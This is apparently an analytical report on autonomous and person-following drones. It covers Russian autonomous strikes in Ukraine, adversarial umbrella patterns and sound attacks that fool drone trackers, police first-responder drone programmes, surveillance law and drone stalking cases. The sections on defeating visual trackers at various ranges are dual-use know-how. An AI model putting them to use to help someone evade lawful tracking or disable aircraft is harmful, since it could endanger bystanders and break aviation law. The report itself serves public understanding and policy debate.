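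Without such details, little can be concluded from one account of a fully autonomous mission. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a report in New Scientist that a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier, with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered. Two Russian soldiers died. These figures don't give a hit rate, because one drone may have killed both men and others may have found nobody to attack. The only evidence is the manufacturer's account of a one-off test.

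#### Decoys and camouflage

Both armies hide equipment under netting and put out dummy vehicles. These old methods also deceive human pilots, so a drone strike on a dummy does not necessarily reveal a weakness in the drone's software. An adversarial pattern, by contrast, exploits the neural network, while a person looking at the same picture sees an umbrella.

Decoys could matter more as software takes over choosing targets. When a pilot points a tracker at a particular truck, the tracker compares later frames with that truck. Software trained to recognise a category, such as fuel tanks, will accept anything that looks enough like one, so a dummy doesn't have to resemble any specific object. Measuring the effect would require knowing how often drones targeted dummies instead of real equipment nearby, and armies have little reason to publish that.

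### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian officials told Kramer, a New York Times reporter, that no pilot had guided it. Operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station, and its software was to choose the exact target near the end of the flight, most likely the propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told him these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system.

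Investigators found small Nvidia computers but no antennas in the wreckage of a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians, and in the wreckage of other drones. The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drones by radio, but not that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone can also fly to programmed coordinates, as DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out.

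The software is stronger evidence. Officials said that the computer was not encrypted, so they could read the stored terrain pictures the drone used to stay on course and code listing the kinds of objects to attack. DroneXL calls this code proof, but the public has only the description given by the officials, who represent a country at war with Russia. The Times photographed two other recovered drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they contained its Jetson Orin computer. That settles which hardware Russia is using, but the account of how this particular drone behaved still rests on the Ukrainian investigation, which is detailed and plausible but which no outside body has checked.

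The term "fully autonomous" in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) best fits the last part of the flight, because people chose the gas station. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

The strike counts against the drone's reliability, though the cause of the failure is unclear. The drone reached the right part of the city without a pilot, which suggests that matching the ground to stored pictures worked. It then failed to get around an apartment building. Because it never reached the gas station, nobody can say whether it would have recognised a propane tank. As far as anyone has reported, the defenders did nothing to deceive its camera, and three people died because of an ordinary navigation error.

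The city's acting mayor told CNN that Russian drones had hit gas stations there 54 times in 24 days. This figure can't be used to calculate a success rate for autonomous drones, because it doesn't separate them from piloted ones and nobody has counted the drones that missed. The air defence commander in Zaporizhzhia thinks that Russia is flying these missions to find and correct the system's mistakes. If so, later versions will perform better than the one that hit the wall.

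### No confirmed use of a pattern or sound attack

No border agency, police force or army has publicly confirmed that anyone used a printed adversarial pattern or a sound attack against a drone that was following a target. The documented interference in the field is jamming, and a claim of satellite navigation spoofing on the US border was discredited within a month.

Real attacks may be rare for several reasons. The umbrella patterns have been public only since August 2025, and the sound attack on the camera mount only since 2026. The only pattern that worked on products has been tested on just three small drone models. Someone running from the police also has simpler options, such as hiding in a car park, a wood or a crowd.

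Attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. An officer who sees the tracking box jump to another pedestrian will probably blame the software and select the suspect again. Armies would also have a reason to keep quiet, since a method that fools enemy trackers is most useful while the enemy doesn't know about it. The absence of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that these attacks are not widespread, but weak evidence that they have never happened.

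### From 12 metres to several hundred

The commercial drones in the umbrella trials started between about 2 and 12 metres from the person. A police drone with a zoom lens may start from hundreds of metres away, which makes the attack harder. The table is for an umbrella as tall as the person. The second and third columns are calculated from the box-size rule. The last is calculated from the fall of sound pressure with distance and leaves out the extra loss from sound absorbed by the air.

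| Distance when following starts | Where the drone stops if the box covers half the umbrella's height | Share of the umbrella's height the box must shrink to for the drone to come within 9 m | Sound pressure, compared with 10 cm away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 6 m | 75% | 1/120 |
| 100 m | 50 m | 9% | 1/1,000 |
| 300 m | 150 m | 3% | 1/3,000 |
| 1,000 m | 500 m | 0.9% | 1/10,000 |

A pattern that brings a small drone within reach of a net would leave a police drone that started at 300 metres still 150 metres away. To bring it closer, the pattern would have to keep working as the umbrella grew much larger in the picture. If the zoom stays the same, a person who is 200 pixels tall at 300 metres would be more than 6,600 pixels tall at 9 metres, several times the height of a high-definition frame. The umbrella would fill the whole picture long before that.

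A drone with a zoom lens can also respond without moving. The height of the box depends on the focal length as well as the distance, so the software can restore a shrunken box by zooming in. Manufacturers do not say how their police models combine zooming and moving. If the software zooms first, the operator would see a close-up of the umbrella's pattern and the drone would stay where it was.

Few people would notice a drone 300 metres away, and the printed umbrellas worked well only up to about 20 metres. A zoom lens could make the pattern look as large as it does up close, but haze and lens shake would blur its details.

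Sound attacks carry over even less well to large professional drones, as the last column of the table shows, so they would depend mainly on access to the hangar to fix a sound source to the aircraft. Zooming in makes the camera more sensitive to any disturbance that gets through. A lens that normally covers 70 degrees covers about 3 degrees at 25 times zoom, so a tiny turn of the camera puts the person out of the picture. The tracker would then lose its target rather than switch to a decoy, because the decoy would leave the picture too unless it stood almost beside the target.

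### When a pilot is watching

Professional crews also have more time to react. A drone approaching at 5 metres per second gets from 12 metres away to 6 in just over a second, too quickly for most people to understand what is happening and press pause. Getting from 100 metres to 50 takes 10 seconds, and a pilot who is looking at the screen during that time will see an umbrella fill the box and will probably take over.

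Agencies want automatic following partly because it frees people for other work, and an agent with a dozen screens may not notice for some time that the tracking box has moved to the wrong person. None of the umbrella or sound trials included a police pilot on duty, so the delay is unknown. An agency could measure it cheaply in training by replaying recorded video in which the tracker has switched targets and timing how long its staff take to notice.

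A suspect trying to escape a drone has to do less than a smuggler trying to capture one. Breaking the tracking for ten seconds beside a crowded station entrance may be enough, at any range and even with a pilot watching. The experiments therefore apply most to escape, at least in principle, and least to capture. The closest thing to a direct test would be to try the umbrella that worked on the three consumer drones against a police model flying 50 or 100 metres away, once with a pilot watching and once without.

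## Surveillance, stalking and the right not to be followed

A flaw that lets people escape a tracking drone would help someone fleeing a stalker as well as someone fleeing the police, because the tracker works the same way whoever launched the drone. A tracker without such flaws would help stalkers as much as police. Whether the flaws do more harm than good depends on who flies these drones, whom they follow, and what else protects those people.

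### Police drones that arrive before the officers

In a "drone as first responder" programme, police keep drones in rooftop docks and send one to an emergency call ahead of the officers. Chula Vista, California, started the first in 2018, according to Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*. A force needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly this way, because the pilot cannot see the aircraft. TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US* (2026) reports that the FAA granted 976 of these waivers from 2018 until it simplified the procedure in April 2025, and more than that in the next ten months. By February 2026 over 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had received one. Fewer agencies than that run a programme, because a waiver only gives permission to fly.

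Newer systems let one operator oversee several drones. An operator with three drones cannot steer each one by hand, so they must follow any target mostly on their own. Matt Rabe, a police inspector in Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, told Law360 that forces have to "do more with less".

In Dearborn, Michigan, the drones can reach an incident in about two and a half minutes. A study published in February 2026 by the Criminal Law and Justice Center at UC Berkeley found that such programmes can shorten response times. It found no evidence that they reduce police shootings or the use of force, or help police solve more cases, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026). Many programmes are only a year or two old, so they may have benefits that nobody has measured yet.

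### Who gets filmed, and how long the video lasts

The case for the programmes rests on emergencies, but the drones also go to minor calls. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites an analysis of Chula Vista's flights that found police often sent drones to calls about homeless people, mental health and loud music. EFF also warned in 2024 that districts with more emergency calls would be under almost constant observation.

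Sonoma County, also in California, used drones to enforce building and land-use rules. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found hundreds of warrantless searches of private yards, homes and windows, and sued in 2025. The county settled in September 2026, agreeing to get a warrant or consent before inspecting homes by drone, limit how long it keeps data, and tell residents when a drone has filmed their property.

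San Francisco's police have proposed looser rules. Their draft policy forbids random "general surveillance" and the tracking of protests and other activity that the First Amendment protects. It would let them keep video for 30 days, or longer if it is part of an open investigation. At a hearing in October 2026 residents asked for a warrant requirement, but the police commission sent the draft to labour negotiations without one. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argue that the department's use of drones has outpaced its written policy and evaded local and state oversight.

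A short retention period protects people whom a drone happens to film, and it limits the damage when video leaks, as San Francisco's did. It also destroys evidence of mistakes. Someone who learns after six weeks that a drone followed them home by mistake would find the video already deleted. A police force could avoid this by deleting the video but keeping a log of tracking events, which contains no faces.

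Many forces do not keep even basic records properly. Nick Donarski, chief technology officer of RotorLab, says in Help Net Security's *Drone program compliance* (2026) that pilots often fail to note a flight's call number and that maintenance histories are scattered across spreadsheets and notebooks. When a defence lawyer asks for the flight data six months later, he says, nobody can piece it together.

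Outsiders have trouble getting the video too. In 2021 a journalist sued Chula Vista for refusing to give him its drone footage. Two years later a California appeals court ruled that the city could not treat all of it as exempt from disclosure.

### What the law allows from the air

US constitutional law gives little protection to someone being followed down a street by a drone. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986) the Supreme Court allowed police to look into a fenced yard from a plane at 1,000 feet without a warrant, and in *Florida v. Riley* (1989) it allowed the same from a helicopter at 400 feet. In both cases officers looked at a fixed place with their own eyes. Katie Inman, a lawyer who used to work at the FAA, told CalMatters that those aircraft had crews, while drones can fly much lower, hover, use thermal cameras and track people.

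The ruling closest to automatic following, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), also concerned planes. Baltimore had hired a company to photograph most of the city from the air in daylight and keep the pictures for 45 days. Each person was only a dot, but analysts could follow a dot back to the house it came from. A federal appeals court held that using these pictures without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The court accepted that police may follow someone for a short time, so a single ten-minute drone flight is probably lawful without a warrant. A fleet that visits the same streets every day and keeps a month of video looks more like Baltimore's archive, though no court has ruled on one.

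State laws on police drones vary. California has no comprehensive statute, Inman says, though a 2021 law requires local boards to approve the drones' purchase and use. Illinois generally requires a warrant and makes police destroy drone recordings within 30 days unless they contain evidence. But police there can fly drones without a warrant for up to 48 hours to stop a suspect from escaping, which is when they would most want a drone to follow someone.

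France has gone further than either state. In 2020 its highest administrative court ordered the Paris police to stop using drones to look for lockdown breaches, because no legal framework covered the images. A 2022 law now allows police drones with a prefect's authorisation, bans facial recognition on them, and limits storage to seven days unless the video is needed in proceedings. The EU's AI Act adds a ban, with exceptions, on police identifying people in public in real time from their faces or other biometric data. A tracker that follows a chosen person by their jacket does not identify them, so it probably falls outside that ban.

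### When a police drone follows the wrong person

No police force has published a case in which its drone switched from following a suspect to following a bystander, and police records would rarely show one. Suppose a suspect runs away at 5 metres per second and the drone's tracking box jumps to a pedestrian walking the other way at 1.5 metres per second. If the pilot takes 30 seconds to notice, the two people are 195 metres apart and the suspect has probably left the picture. Meanwhile, officers on the ground are heading for the pedestrian.

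A pilot who looks back from another screen ten seconds after the tracker switches to the wrong person still sees a box around someone walking. The tracker may not raise a warning either, since the sound attack on the camera mount barely changed its confidence score. A thermal camera makes the mistake even harder to spot because it does not show the colour of clothing.

The bystander may face armed officers who believe they have been watching a suspect continuously. The law offers limited help. In *Hill v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of a man whom police had reasonably mistaken for someone else. A court might well find it reasonable for officers to trust the tracking box on the screen, at least until tracking errors become better known. A bystander who noticed the drone and hid under an umbrella would look more suspicious.

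The harm is less visible if the officers never reach the bystander, because the drone may film that person walking home without the bystander or the police knowing. Flock Safety, which sells cameras and drones to police, has added licence-plate reading to its drones, so one that followed the wrong car could also record whose car it was.

The drone already stores a template of the person the pilot chose, so the software could easily show it beside the live picture for an officer to compare before anyone makes a stop. The force could also tell people afterwards that a drone had followed them by mistake. Sonoma County has agreed to give residents similar notice when it films their property.

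### People stalked by private drones

Xie and colleagues cite a case from Canonsburg, Pennsylvania, as an example of how people misuse following drones. Andreassi (2024), in *Canonsburg man accused of using drone to stalk teenage girls*, reports that a 13-year-old girl told police a neighbour's drone had followed her at least 80 to 90 times, including on her trampoline and on the way to the park. Police identified five more cases involving children, some of whom ran from house to house to avoid being seen. A WPXI report of the same title adds that the drone often came within 10 feet of the girl and that her family moved away because of it. The accused man denied the allegations, and a judge sent the case to trial, according to the Observer-Reporter.

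Prosecutors elsewhere have won convictions. The Harrisonburg Citizen's *What happens when a drone stalks you?* describes a Virginia woman whose family covered their windows with sheets after a drone began coming to their farm up to five times a day. Foley (2024), in *Jeffery Dean Scheel v. State of Indiana*, upheld a conviction for harassing a family with a drone. UKNIP's *Salisbury Man Sentenced for Indecent Images After Drone Incident at School* (2026) reports the English case. Gazeta.ru's *Мужчина следил за бывшей девушкой с помощью дрона* (2026) reports the Italian case, citing the Italian outlet Today.

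| Place | What the drone did | How police linked it to a pilot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockingham County, Virginia, 2024 | Hovered over a family and followed them around their farm | Its Wi-Fi name, then a drone-detection tower | Guilty plea to six counts; two years in prison, all suspended |
| Decatur County, Indiana, 2022 | Hovered over children on a trampoline and in kayaks | A neighbour saw it fly back to a man wearing flying goggles | 360 days in jail, 352 of them suspended |
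| Salisbury, England, 2023 | Closely followed children on school playing fields | Reports from two schools | 19 months in prison, suspended, for endangering people with an aircraft and for indecent images |
| Udine, Italy, to 2025 | Filmed a woman and her new partner | Pictures in the seized drone's memory | Former partner charged and barred from approaching her |

None of these reports describes a drone following anyone automatically, and some details suggest that a person was steering. The Indiana defendant wore goggles that showed him the drone's view. In Virginia, the drone repeatedly flew at the woman and backed away while she aimed a BB gun at it.

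### Could a victim use the attack in self-defence?

Xie and colleagues argue that the person who attacks a following drone may be the person it is being used to stalk. The victim could capture the drone, identify the pilot and use the flight logs to show what the pilot was doing. The Virginia and Italian cases support the idea that a drone's data can serve as evidence. In Virginia, police matched the flight data on the seized drone with the tower's records, and in Udine the drone's memory held pictures the woman had not known about.

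The umbrella would probably not have helped the girl in Canonsburg or the woman in Virginia. It deceives a tracker, so it has no effect on a drone that a person is flying by hand, and people on the ground cannot easily tell which kind is overhead. The drones came within about 3 metres of the girl and 6 metres of the woman, so they were already within the 9-metre reach that Xie and colleagues give for a net gun. A victim who wants the drone to go away also gains little by drawing it closer.

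#### The law on bringing down a drone

Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft and makes it a crime to deliberately damage, destroy or disable one, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. A Florida man was sentenced to 15 months and had to pay $8,200 for shooting at a sheriff's drone (Green, 2026, *Ocala man receives 15-month prison sentence for shooting at police drone*). The drone was watching his land while deputies tried to arrest him on a warrant, so his case is little guide to how a court would treat a stalking victim who shot at a drone.

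Courts have sometimes been lenient with people who damage drones. In 2015 a Kentucky judge dismissed a criminal mischief charge against a man who had shot down a drone over his home (McNabb, 2015, *Judge Rules KY “Drone Slayer” Had the Right to Shoot Down Drone*). That local ruling on a state charge does not bind federal prosecutors. A Pennsylvania woman had to pay $600 for hitting a neighbour's drone with gravel, according to AP's *Woman ordered to pay $600 for throwing rock at drone*.

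Firing a net at a drone would clearly fall under the federal law. Opening a patterned umbrella on your own lawn is a less clear case, because you never touch the aircraft, but a prosecutor could argue that opening it to cause a crash counts as deliberately disabling the drone. No court appears to have decided the point. The usual defence, that the person had to act to prevent immediate injury, is hard to apply when the drone is only being used to watch someone.

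Fear of this law has already hurt a victim. In Canonsburg, a man in the girl's home pointed an unloaded handgun at the drone, and it left. A letter then appeared on the family's door, saying it was a crime to point a gun at a drone. The girl's mother told police that the letter had discouraged her from reporting the incident.

#### Who is underneath, and who owns it

A falling drone can hit someone. The drone's owner in the $600 case said two blades broke off and nearly struck him in the face. Without air resistance, a 249-gram drone that falls from 10 metres would land with about 24 joules of energy, about as much as a 2-kilogram drone carries at 5 metres per second. The people most likely to be underneath a drone in a back garden are the victim and her children.

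The drone may also have nothing to do with the person it seems to be watching. In 2021, Florida deputies sent one to search a business property after a burglary, and someone on the neighbouring property shot it down. The shooter was sentenced to four years in prison, though for possessing a gun illegally as a convicted felon, according to *Multi-Convicted Felon Sentenced To Four Years In Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Middle District of Florida. As more police forces send drones to routine calls, more of the drones over people's homes will belong to them.

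#### Finding the pilot instead

The Virginia case shows a safer method. While the drone hovered, the woman's partner tried to join its Wi-Fi network on his phone and saw that the network's name contained the drone's identification number, which gave investigators their first lead. The state then lent them a trailer-mounted tower that detects drones and records where they take off. Police searched the pilot's home about nine weeks after the family found the number. He lived less than a mile away, and the woman remembered meeting him only once, when he serviced her chimney.

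She lived with covered windows for nine weeks and needed friends with the right contacts to get the tower. When she first reported a drone in 2020, police told her there was little they could do. The family's impatience for something that works at once is understandable. Biometric Update's *Police drone programs raise questions about use of AI, facial recognition* describes federal grants that help local agencies detect and identify unlawful drones, with much of the spending tied to events such as the 2026 World Cup. Lending that equipment to stalking investigations between events would probably help victims more than an umbrella.

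The umbrella makes most sense against a small drone that is following someone on its own, such as the two models that crashed in the trials. Even then, walking indoors is safer and legal, and it does not depend on which drone is overhead.

### A drone that follows into the woods

People have long escaped aircraft by running under trees. In October 2026 Aniket Bera, a computer scientist at Purdue University, posted a 44-second video of a drone chasing a person through a forest. TechSpot's *Watch this autonomous drone chase a person through a forest without GPS* (2026) reports that the drone flew without satellite positioning, a map or a connection to outside computers. When the person disappeared behind a trunk, the software predicted where they were heading until they reappeared.

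The video shows that such a chase is possible, but not how often it succeeds, and Bera's laboratory has not published a paper on it. Labels in the video match the names of two open-source projects from the University of Hong Kong. The code and parts list for one of them, a fast drone that steers by lidar, are free to download. A skilled hobbyist could therefore attempt something similar, though a shop-bought drone is much easier to use.

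A drone that predicts a hidden person's path would take away the option of escaping by hiding, which requires no equipment, from both suspects and victims. Lidar might also protect the drone from distance pulling. But predicting the path could lead the drone to follow the wrong person, especially outside a railway station. The risk is much lower on an empty forest trail, where whoever steps out from behind a tree is almost certainly the target.

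### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest that public support for police drones depends on their use. In a 2012 Monmouth University poll, 80 per cent of Americans supported using drones for search and rescue and 67 per cent for tracking down runaway criminals, but only 23 per cent for issuing speeding tickets. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 54 per cent of Americans said private drones should not be allowed to fly near people's homes.

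Both surveys predate the first-responder programmes, and neither covered software that picks out a person and follows them. If the pattern still holds, most people would accept a drone that follows an armed robber but dislike one sent to a loud party. The same programmes now fly drones for both purposes.

The packed hearings in California show strong opposition, but people who attend hearings are not a random sample. Residents also do not always get a say in advance. San Francisco's police accepted a $9.4 million donation from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen to expand their drones and surveillance systems, and Biometric Update notes that gifts, grants and trial offers from manufacturers can bypass public debate.

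### What each side wants

Police argue that drones get them to incidents faster, calm dangerous situations and help solve crimes. There is good evidence that drones speed up response, but the Berkeley study found none that they help solve crimes. Anna Carney, president of the campaign group Stop Crime SF, told the San Francisco commission that safety and privacy "shouldn't be competing interests". Border agencies value the reach of small drones, which US Customs and Border Protection has called a "game changer" for border security.

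Civil liberties groups mostly ask for limits on these programmes. EFF wants communities consulted before a purchase, along with flight logs, regular reviews and firm retention limits. Some residents go further and want San Francisco to cancel its contract with Skydio. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, told Law360 that he worries people will stop feeling free if there are always official cameras overhead. This objection would apply even if the drones had no security flaws, and better tracking would strengthen it.

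Skydio began by helping athletes film themselves. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, now describes drones that could fly at 100 miles per hour and software that listens to emergency calls and recommends sending a drone. Such a system would involve fewer people at each step, so a tracking error would be less likely to be caught.

Alfred Chen, one of the researchers on the umbrella study, sees both "tremendous potential and significant risk" in the technology, according to UC Irvine. Xie's call to rethink its use in public and in police work is based on trials of three consumer models and no police drones. Those trials are a better reason to test police drones before relying on them than to withdraw them. The advice is better supported for consumer drones, which the researchers tested directly.

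Manufacturers could also make consumer drones follow a person only after that person accepts tracking by waving, which some DJI models already allow, and leave police models unchanged. A stalker could then no longer make a drone follow a stranger by tapping a screen. They could still fly it by hand, but that takes constant attention and some skill.
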